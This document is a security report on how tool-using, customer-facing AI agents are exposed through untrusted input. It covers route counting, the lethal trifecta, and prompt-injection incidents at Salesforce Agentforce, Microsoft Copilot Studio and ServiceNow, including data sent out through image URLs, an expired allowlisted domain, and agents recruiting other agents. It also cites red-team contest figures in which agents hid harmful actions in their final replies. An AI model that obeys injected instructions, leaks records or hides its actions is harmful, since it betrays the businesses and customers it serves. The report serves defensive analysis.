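# Exposure across systems when AI agents use tools and deal with customers

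## What a customer-facing agent with tools is connected to

A customer-facing AI agent is a language model that a business connects to its support chat or inbox and to its own records, so that it can carry out requests as well as answer questions. Software runs the model in a loop in which it reads a message, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it has a reply to send. The agent may trace a parcel, correct an address or issue a refund without an employee handling the case. To do this, it needs access to systems that people outside the business normally cannot reach, but it acts on messages from those same people.

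Shared standards have made the links easier to build. The most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and services. Anthropic, the AI company that launched MCP, said in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that it did so because every new data source had needed its own custom connection. By July 2026 the main MCP software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, and the TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion downloads in total, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These figures can't be used to estimate how many firms let one agent both talk to customers and change records, because automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly and the kits also serve coding assistants and internal tools.

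### A retailer's support agent

Consider an invented retailer that sells furniture online and runs a single agent for all its customer support. The agent has these connections:

| Outsiders can write | The agent reads | The agent sends to | The agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Orders | Chat reply | Refunds |
| Emails | Customer records | Email | Customer records |
| Attachments | Staff notes | Courier request | Staff notes |
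| The courier's status responses | | | |

Anyone who finds the website can send chat messages, emails and attachments. Less obviously, the courier's status responses, which come from another company's computers, can also include free text, such as a driver's note about where he left a parcel. The retailer doesn't control who writes that text.

Orders, customer records and staff notes are internal systems, meaning stores or services that outsiders cannot normally reach. Employees use the notes to leave one another remarks, such as that a customer has complained twice and should get free delivery next time. The agent both reads and adds to the notes and customer records, so a sentence it writes on Monday may be part of its input on Friday.

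### One message, from the chat window to the reply

A customer writes in a retailer's chat that order 48213 is marked as delivered but hasn't arrived, and she asks for a refund. Her message goes first to the harness, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines as the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The harness combines the message with the retailer's standing instructions (its refund policy and tone of voice), a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. It sends all of this as one text to the model, which often runs on an outside provider's computers.

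A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as an order lookup or a refund. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a server offers the tools, and a client on the harness's side requests the list of tools from it. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally states the inputs the tool accepts. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself, based on the context and the user's words.

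The model reaches the order database only through the harness. It produces a short piece of structured text containing the name of the lookup tool and the number 48213, and the harness turns that text into a request. The harness sends the request with an access token, a digital credential that lets software act on a service within stated limits, called its scope. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes the exchange. The client presents the token, and the server that holds the data answers the request if the token is valid. This check establishes that the retailer's agent may look up orders, but it does not examine the chat message that prompted the lookup or the person who wrote it.

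Some connections lack even that check. The November 2025 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) made authorisation optional, though servers that supported it over the web were to accept access tokens in the way just described. The July 2026 release tightened several rules, for example by tying a client's credentials to the authority that issued them. The project also said that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

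The order system returns the item, the price, the address and the delivery status. The harness adds them to the long text and runs the model again. This second run outputs a call for the courier's tracking entry, the third a call for a refund of £85, the fourth a call for a staff note, and the fifth the apology and confirmation that the customer sees. One message has led to five runs of the model and four tool calls, one of which moved money. A failed call does not necessarily end the process, because the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass execution errors back to the model so that it can correct its inputs and try again.

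Since July 2026, each MCP request has been self-contained, so servers need not remember anything between calls. A server that has to keep track of something, such as a half-filled shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model repeats in later calls. Under the specification's guidance, a server that can tell who is calling should check the caller's right to use the identifier every time, rather than accept the identifier as proof of that right. The same guidance applies to other identifiers, such as order numbers, which anyone might have read off a discarded box.

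The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the client show the user what it is about to send. Whether this helps depends on who the user is. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer (who builds and runs the product around the model) and the user, who starts the agent and gives it its goals. A programmer using a coding assistant has good reason to refuse a bad action when asked to confirm it. At the retailer, the user is the customer. Asking her to confirm her own refund protects her against a misunderstanding, but it doesn't protect the retailer against her. Any check on the retailer's behalf has to happen outside the chat window.

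### Text from outsiders, authority from the business

Untrusted input is any text the agent reads that someone without authority over the task could have written. All four entries in the table's left-hand column qualify, even when the writer is honest. A customer is entitled to ask for a refund but not to rewrite the refund policy, and she could try to do either through the same chat window.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its author has no right to instruct the model. In the direct form, a customer might tell the agent to ignore its refund limit. In the indirect form, the instruction is in material the agent retrieves, such as a PDF that claims to document a broken table leg but has a line in small print telling the reader to change the email address on the account. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of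 Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the sources of indirect injections. They distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. An injected instruction can ask for something those rules allow. Support agents routinely change email addresses, but the instruction in the PDF came from someone with no right to give it.

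The weakness comes from the way the harness assembles its text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to separate instructions from the content they are supposed to operate on. A language model receives policy, conversation and attachment as one sequence, whereas a well-built database query keeps the command separate from the customer's name, so nothing entered as a name can become a command. The harness can label the parts, and developers train models to respect the labels, but this training only makes a model less likely to obey the wrong part.

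An injected instruction would achieve little if the agent had no more authority than the person who wrote the instruction. An agent with more authority can become a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory, which also held the billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

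Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. He insisted that the code for writing the output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler a permission for an unrelated purpose. The retailer runs the same risk each time it connects its agent to something new. A lookup tool that was harmless while the agent could only answer the person in the chat may become harmful once the agent can email any address.

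Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for her own output file, and knowing the billing file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to it. The nearest equivalent at the retailer would be a token, issued when the customer logs in, that gives access only to her orders. The agent is more exposed than Tymshare's compiler, though, because text that reaches it can influence which tool it uses as well as the inputs to that tool. The compiler's user could choose which file the program wrote to, but not what kind of action it took.

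Least privilege is the principle that a component gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of the principle and applies it to every program and every user of a system. Under this principle, the credential the agent uses to ask the courier about a parcel should not also give access to the staff notes. The principle is hard to follow in support work because nobody knows before a message arrives whether it will call for a tracking number or a refund, so an agent tends to hold access for every kind of request it might receive.

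### Three designs compared

A chatbot that only answers questions is connected to strangers and public help pages. Prompt injection can still make it produce text the retailer would disown. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. "Harmless" slightly understates the risk to a business, since a customer may act on a wrong answer about returns, but the bot cannot leak a record it has never read or issue a refund it has no tool for.

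An internal assistant that only staff use can have wide access to records, and perhaps the power to change them. Its users are employees, whom the retailer can identify and hold to account. It still handles untrusted input when, for example, an employee asks it to summarise this morning's complaints, because outsiders wrote those emails and attachments. Restricting the assistant to staff controls who can ask it questions and who sees the answers. An outsider who plants an instruction in a complaint has to wait for an employee to open it, and sees no reply unless the assistant can also send something out.

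The retailer's agent does the jobs of both the answering bot and the internal assistant. Outsiders can write to it directly at any hour and as often as they like, it has the internal assistant's access to records, and its answers go back to the person who wrote. OpenAI advises businesses to review capabilities in combination as well as individually, and gives the example that access to sensitive data combined with a way to send it outside creates a path for disclosure. A business that merges the two systems to save on software creates this combination even if it adds no new tool, because the answering bot can send messages out and the internal assistant can read the data.

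A human support clerk has every connection in the table too, and retailers have long managed with clerks. In response to this point, OpenAI's guide describes an invoice that could be processed by an employee, conventional software or an agent. During the work, a subscription to a document-signing service turns out to be about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks a superior. The software stops because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal serves its task and try to pay, and the supplier and the amount might both be within its limits. This is a thought experiment from a company that sells agents, it comes with no failure rate, and a hurried clerk might pay as well. The difference in speed is harder to dispute. A clerk who misreads the refund policy gets through a few dozen cases before the end of the shift, whereas an agent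 with the same misreading applies it to every conversation it is holding at that moment.

To compare deployments, OpenAI uses the effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible after enforced controls are applied. A payment system that rejects any refund above the price of the order is an enforced control and works regardless of what the model has read, whereas a standing instruction to be careful with refunds is not an enforced control. The guide applies the measure to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which is simpler than the retailer's agent. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what goes out by that path, but the agent has already read the records by then, and they may still get out by another permitted path. The retailer's agent can draw on three data stores and send text out in three ways, so requiring approval only for its emails would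 still let data from all three stores out through chat replies and courier requests.

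## How each added connection multiplies the routes to harm

A route is a chain of connections that leads from an untrusted input to a disclosure or a change. The retailer's agent has a disclosure route wherever an outsider's text could cause it to read something from a data store and send it out, and an alteration route wherever that text could cause it to change something, such as a delivery address. Routes increase faster than connections because each new connection can combine with many existing ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's exposure as growing with "the product of the additions rather than their sum".

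### Counting the routes

A rough count needs four numbers: the untrusted inputs (i), the stores the agent can read (s), the outlets through which it can send text (o) and the kinds of change it can make (c). Any input can combine with any store and any outlet, and any input can combine with any kind of change, so:

- disclosure routes = i × s × o
- alteration routes = i × c

In the retailer's table, i is 4, and s, o and c are each 3. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 disclosure routes and 4 × 3 = 12 alteration routes, or 48 in total. A chatbot with one input, one store and one outlet has a single route. If the store holds only public help pages, that route discloses nothing private.

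| Design | Inputs (i) | Stores (s) | Outlets (o) | Changes (c) | Disclosure routes | Alteration routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retailer's agent | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| With one more outlet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| With staff notes as an input | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| With both | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 15 | 75 |

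The extra outlet could be as simple as a chat window that displays images from any web address. An injected instruction might get the agent to include an image whose address contains a customer's phone number. When her browser requests the image, whoever runs the server at that address can read the number in the request. Any of the four inputs could start this and any of the three stores could supply the data, so the outlet adds 12 routes.

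The agent gains a fifth input without anyone adding a connection, because it reads the staff notes it has written. If it copies part of a customer's complaint into a note, it will later read an outsider's words labelled as internal remarks. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, distinguishes an injection that ends with its session from one that enters an agent's persistent memory and loads again in every later session. He advises businesses to log each write to memory as a security event. At the retailer, the ability to write notes raises the number of routes from 48 to 60, although it looks like the least dangerous of the three kinds of change.

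Adding both the outlet and the input gives 75 routes rather than 72, because the new outlet also serves the new input. With everything else fixed, a fourth outlet adds 12 routes and a fifth adds another 12. This growth is linear, whereas *Trivial Trojans* (2025) claims that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface". Doubling all four numbers would take the retailer from 48 routes to 336, seven times as many.

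### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three ingredients that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. These correspond to s, i and o in the formula, provided the store holds private data. If any of the three is zero, there are no disclosure routes.

The combination is easy to create by accident. Willison points out that the Model Context Protocol encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and that one tool often supplies more than one part of the combination. A tool that reads an inbox gives access to both private correspondence and whatever strangers send. He calls the ways of getting data out "almost limitless", since any tool that can make a web request can send data out, and so can a link that a user clicks.

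In a September post, Willison (2025) argued that the only reliable way to prevent this class of attack is to remove one of the three ingredients, and that the outlet is generally the easiest to remove. For a customer-facing agent, the outlet is the hardest of the three to remove, because the agent's job is to answer customers and its chat replies are an outlet. The retailer could drop the email and courier connections, but 12 disclosure routes would remain through the chat.

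Removing every outlet would still leave the 12 alteration routes. If an attachment gets the agent to replace the email address on an account, the harm is done once the record changes, even if the agent sends nothing to the attacker. Willison made a related point in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). A diagram accompanying Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a design guideline, marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, and he objected that this combination can cause harm even without access to private data.

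### Tools that are safe separately

*AGATE* (2026) uses the term "compositional attack" for harm spread across several operations that can each be legitimate, such as reading a file and forwarding a message. Whether they cause harm together depends on their order, their inputs and the authority behind them. A review that examines the retailer's tools individually could therefore approve all of them and miss every disclosure route.

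*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves formally that abilities that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The proof uses three items, which for the retailer would be the ability to read customer records, the ability to email any address, and a forbidden outcome in which a customer's details reach a stranger. That outcome becomes possible only when an agent has both abilities.

To check a larger system, a reviewer starts with its abilities, adds whatever the rules make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. The system is unsafe if the result includes a forbidden outcome. Spera also shows that removing an ability from a safe system can't make it unsafe, so a list of the smallest unsafe combinations is enough to tell every safe system from every unsafe one. If the retailer forbids every disclosure and every change started by an outsider's text, that list consists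 of the 48 routes.

Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is old and that security researchers have studied privilege gained through combined capabilities for decades. He applies it to agents and tries to show that the condition is common in practice. Among 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of multi-tool tasks, 42.6% included a step that depended on several capabilities together (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The runs were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how often tools depend on one another in this way, not how often anything leaked. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the methods.

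### What happens when researchers combine real tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, came closer to measuring harm. They collected 1,360 publicly listed MCP servers, which offered 12,230 tools, and looked for tools that could read outside text, read private data or send text out. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions and three reviewers checked its labels, which left 5,666 suspected tools. The researchers then ran these in a working MCP application, planting fake secrets where they could, and confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools collected.

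Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send text out, with a few counted more than once. Only two servers had all three abilities. A reviewer who checked each server separately for all three would have passed nearly all the servers, yet an agent connected to three ordinary servers can easily have the same abilities. Multiplying the three figures gives about 37.6 million possible combinations, but that total is of little use to a business because no agent is connected to all of these tools and most of the combinations make no sense as a sequence of work.

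To test whether such combinations worked, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools, nine of them by randomly pairing tools from different servers. They put an instruction on a web page or in a similar outside source, then gave Cursor, a coding application, a routine request that would lead it to read that source. A trial counted as a success if private data reached the intended recipient. Nine of the ten chains succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the most successful did so eight times. In total, 36 of the 100 trials succeeded.

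The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a model is easier to lead through tools whose functions are related. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, and ten chains are too few to establish it. If it is right, customer support agents would be easier to lead in this way, because orders, customer records and email are used for the same work.

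The choice of model made a larger difference. The researchers tested one chain (fetch a page, read a file, send an email) with seven model options, five applications and three wordings of the instruction, and ran each combination they could five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 trials and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each ran 75 trials without leaking it. The connections were the same in all of these runs, so the number of routes could not have predicted which runs would leak the data.

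Those zeros are some evidence against Willison's statement that an attacker can "easily" trick any agent with all three ingredients. He answers such figures by saying that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will keep looking for the 1% that gets through. The experiment cannot rule out that some attacks would get through. A true success rate of 4% would still produce 75 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The experiment also used three wordings fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can rewrite an instruction that fails.

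The study has several limits for retailers. The applications ran every tool call without asking a person, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation steps could lower the success rate in practice. They also could not obtain the accounts that about 30% of the servers required, so the 8.7% may be an undercount. The victims were users of desktop and coding applications. The study shows that separately useful tools can form a working disclosure route, but it does not estimate how often this happens to support agents.

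### Why 48 routes are not 48 equal risks

Some routes are only theoretical. A driver could plant an instruction in his delivery note that gets the agent to put a customer's phone number in a chat reply, but the reply goes to the customer, so the driver learns nothing unless he is also the one chatting. Software that lists routes mechanically also includes theoretical ones. *AgentRaft* (2026) extracts every path without loops from tools that retrieve data to tools that transmit it. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) works backwards from tools with serious effects, deliberately lists too many chains, and then uses a language model to discard those that make no practical sense.

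Other routes are blocked, often many at a time. If the order system returns only the orders of the customer who has logged in, all 12 disclosure routes through that store lose most of their value to a thief. The routes' chances of success are also linked, because all 48 run through the same model. A model that ignores an injected instruction in an email will probably ignore it in an attachment too, and one weakness could open dozens of routes at once. If each route had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 38%, but that calculation leaves out their shared dependence on the model.

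Severity varies even more. Suppose 40 routes can reveal only that a parcel has arrived, costing the retailer £1 in goodwill each time, and one route can pay out an £85 refund. If all 41 are equally likely to succeed, the refund route accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected loss.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, compare a plain count of an agent's risky tools with a weighted one. In the weighted count, reversible changes score 1, while irreversible actions, payments and anything visible outside the organisation score 4. They justify the 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium ones, but 3 would also do this, so the weights are best read as a ranking. The retailer's refund, email and courier tools would score 4 each, and its tools for editing customer records and staff notes 1 each, giving a weighted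 count of 14 compared with a plain count of 5.

The weighting rightly puts refunds ahead of notes, but it gives the note-writing tool the lowest score of any risky tool, even though that tool can turn a passing message into a permanent input. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their labels apply to single tools and so don't capture that a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination. To account for severity as well as combinations, a business has to count the combinations and then judge how bad each would be.

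*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) shows what a business can miss if it only counts the routes it has closed. Kearns tested an agent that writes medical reports, before and after a redesign that narrowed what it could reach, with 500 attack trials on five models. The success rate of attacks aimed outside the report task, such as disclosing data or misusing tools, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. Yet 35 attacks still succeeded against the new design, and 32 of them changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. Kearns grouped the attacks by goal only after the trials, so the split is exploratory, but the pattern is plausible because the agent must be able to write a diagnosis however narrow its access is. Similarly, the retailer's agent can make a refund it is entitled to make, but to a customer whose story is false.

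### Measures that take the consequences into account

OpenAI's August 2026 guide proposes three measures for comparing agents. The reachable surface is all the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. The retailer's table is roughly a list of this surface. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

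The guide's agent that drafts replies to customer cases has a broad reachable surface. If a person approves every message and the agent has no other way to send text, the worst it can complete alone is an unsent draft. If the same agent can also make the retailer's courier request without approval, the worst it can complete alone is disclosing a customer's record to another company.

The maximum completed effect also depends on repetition, which the route count does not include. Suppose the retailer's payment system refers any refund over £100 to a manager. A single call can pay out no more than £100 without approval, but an agent deceived by a false story might make hundreds of such calls. Unless a separate limit stops the series, the maximum effect is the total refunded before anyone has to decide. Mistakes can similarly build up over repeated steps without an attacker.

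These measures are only as reliable as the inventory they are based on, and inventories are often poor. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined published "skills", which are packages that add abilities to an agent. About one in eight came with a list of tools that its author wanted approved in advance, and fewer than a quarter of those lists matched what the package could do. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard inventory that records, among other things, where trusted input ends, which actions need approval and which can affect the outside world. Even with an accurate inventory, the number of routes depends on how items are grouped. If the retailer listed contact details, payment details and purchase history separately instead of as "customer records", the count would rise from three stores to five and from 48 routes to 72, with no change to the system.

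For that reason, the count is of no use as a score or for comparing one business with another. It works better for examining a proposed change, provided the business draws up its list the same way before and after. If the retailer wants its agent to send text messages, the formula gives 12 new disclosure routes. Someone can write them out in a few minutes and ask which enforced control stops each one.

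The same exercise helps decide what to remove. Ending the courier requests would remove 12 routes, all of them disclosures. Hiding the courier's free-text notes from the agent would also remove 12, but three of those are alteration routes, including one by which a stranger's delivery note could lead to a refund. The agent could still track parcels from the courier's standard status codes, but it could no longer tell a customer that the driver left her table with a neighbour.

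## How text from outsiders reaches internal records and outbound messages

An agent can act on an outsider's words even when the outsider isn't in the chat. Suppose the furniture retailer adds a web form for trade enquiries, such as a hotel's request for forty chairs. The form asks for a name, an email address and a description of the order, and anyone can fill it in without logging in. The website saves each submission as a new customer record. When a sales employee asks the agent to summarise the week's enquiries, the harness gives the model every new record, including the descriptions.

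If someone puts an instruction in the description box of a web enquiry form, the agent may read it while working on an employee's task. It may then look up other customers and send what it finds to an outside address. This breaks no access rules, because the form accepts text from strangers, the agent is allowed to read enquiries and send email, and the employee is allowed to see other customers' records. Even if the database records that the enquiry came from the web, the agent presents the same access token whether the employee or the enquiry prompted the lookup.

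The attack is also hard to notice because the outsider may have submitted the form weeks earlier, and the employee sees only a summary, which may not mention the extra lookup. Researchers at three security companies have demonstrated versions of this attack in products from Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow.

### ForcedLeak: a sales form and an expired domain

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and prospects, and Agentforce is its platform for building agents that work with those records. The security company Noma found a way to get data out of Agentforce and named it ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with a feature called Web-to-Lead. This feature turns a submitted website form into a "lead", the record of a possible customer.

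According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), an outsider's instructions went into a lead form's description field, which holds up to 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the Agentforce agent about that lead, the agent followed the instructions, collected data about other leads and sent it out in the web address of an image. The same could happen in a retailer's chat window that displays images.

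Salesforce's defence against this was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a browser may load material. An attacker's server would not normally be on the list, but one of the listed domains had expired, and Noma's researchers registered it for about $5 (Particle.news, *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*). The browser then accepted a server they controlled.

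ThaiCERT attributes the flaw to three weaknesses: the agent did not properly check the context of the text it read, it complied too readily with injected instructions, and the content security policy could be bypassed. Salesforce's fix addressed the third. On 8 September the company began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce, and it also secured the expired domain, according to a timeline from Nudge Security. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

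A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of the software, that the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs". This supports Noma's account of how the data left. But restricting URLs doesn't stop an agent from following instructions in a lead, and it leaves other ways to send data out. No criminals are known to have stolen data through ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* still advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions, which the URL restriction would not remove.

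### PipeLeak and ShareLeak: two more forms

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, disclosed PipeLeak, which also began with a public lead form in Agentforce. When an employee later asked the agent to review the lead, the agent carried out the outsider's instruction as if it were part of that request, according to an article on longform.social.

According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for actions an agent takes by email. The new default suggests that data got out by email, which a list of trusted web addresses does not restrict. Confirmation depends on an employee noticing that an email contains data she never asked the agent to send.

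There is less public evidence for PipeLeak than for the Microsoft flaw that Capsule disclosed with it. According to press coverage of Capsule's research, Salesforce had not issued an advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published, or given it a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of flaws. Salesforce accepted in a statement that there was a scenario to fix, but gave no technical account of it. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) lists both findings with an AI-generated summary, so it adds little independent confirmation. No real theft through PipeLeak has come to light.

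The Microsoft flaw, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. An outsider entered text in a public comment field on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists. The text reached the agent without any reliable separation from the agent's own instructions, and the agent sent company data out. According to the longform.social article, data left even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious.

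According to Claw Times, Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. The official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), fits those dates, showing that Microsoft reserved CVE-2026-21520 on 30 December and published the entry on 22 January. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and states that an attacker needed no login and no action by a victim. It also lists an official fix and Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none" but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

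These entries support Capsule's account that the flaw existed, was serious and was fixed. They don't confirm how the data flowed, because the published description mentions only the exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised person. For nearly three months, a customer who read it would not have learned from it that the cause was text in a form.

Claw Times also claimed that Microsoft's "four-month-old patch" did not fully prevent data theft. By the site's own dates, the patch was three months old, and according to the longform.social article, the successful theft happened before the fix. Without confirmation from Microsoft or Capsule, the claim is weak evidence that the patch failed.

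### ServiceNow agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to handle support tickets and other requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and hand over work that one can't do alone. Aaron Costello, then chief of software security research at AppOmni, showed that text in a ticket could start such a handover.

Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that categorises and summarises tickets and one that reads, creates and updates records. He then set up a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, he put an instruction in the description of a new ticket. When the administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, it called the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against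 prompt injection was on throughout.

The data left through a record that the attacker could already open, not by email or through an image, so changing a record can also disclose data. If the retailer's customers can see a field for delivery instructions on their account pages, customer records count as outlets for data as well as things an agent can change. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where ServiceNow could send email, to email data out.

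By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. The administrator was entitled to read the restricted ticket, so the access rules allowed the agent to read it too. Nothing prevented the text of a ticket from influencing which agent was called. This differs from BodySnatcher, a flaw in ServiceNow's authentication that Costello described separately in *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)*.

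ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company planned no change to the product but updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. In November, The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as calling the discovery alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

He objected to the defaults. Both language models that customers could choose supported discovery. ServiceNow grouped agents into one team when a customer published them to the same channel, and marked each published agent as discoverable. An administrator could therefore link a harmless agent to a powerful one without meaning to. As with Tymshare's compiler, a permission added for one purpose became available for another.

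This amounts to a case for making discovery opt-in, so that an administrator would have to choose which agents could recruit others before any of them did. Costello's published advice is for customers, however, and doesn't demand that ServiceNow change its defaults. He recommends putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs, and having a person review every use of a tool that can change records or send email. In ServiceNow's defence, handing over work is the purpose of the feature, and customers who switched it on would still have the same exposure. Opt-in would mainly help organisations that don't know the link exists, which are also the least likely to read the updated documentation.

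AppOmni's article promotes the company's own product, which monitors for this kind of attack. With ServiceNow's confirmation, the basic facts depend less on AppOmni's word. Costello describes only his own tests and reports no real exploitation.

### How often models follow injected instructions

A successful demonstration shows that a data flow is possible, but not how often a model will obey the text. Public red-teaming contests, in which participants try to make models misbehave, give a better idea of the frequency. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models.

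Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a field in a tool's result. To succeed, the participant usually had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and then give a final reply that concealed it. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, 8,648 in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.82% in scenarios where agents used tools for work such as online shopping and finance, which are the closest to customer support, and 2.51% in coding scenarios.

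Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers often have to guess both. But the rates are too low for a business in one respect, because they exclude harmful actions that the agent failed to conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, but often failed to conceal it. Concealment makes little difference if no employee reads the agent's reply before the data leaves.

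The contest tested models from late 2025, and newer models do better. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest, chosen because they tended to work on several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses a larger set of 1,810. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

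| Model | Reported by | Attacks in the set | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 1,130 | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Anthropic | 1,130 | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | – | 27.0% |
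| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | – | 8.5% |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both sets and did worse in OpenAI's, which suggests that those attacks were harder. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards and competitors' models through their public services, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Each company was reporting on a product it sells, although the attacks came from outside the companies.

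Developers' internal tests can give a different ranking. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models with indirect injections from an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna was slightly safer than Sol on that test, but more than twice as likely to fail within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks. Astra reduced the failure rate against GPT-Red to 0.21%, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so this is weaker evidence than a similar result against an attacker not used in training.

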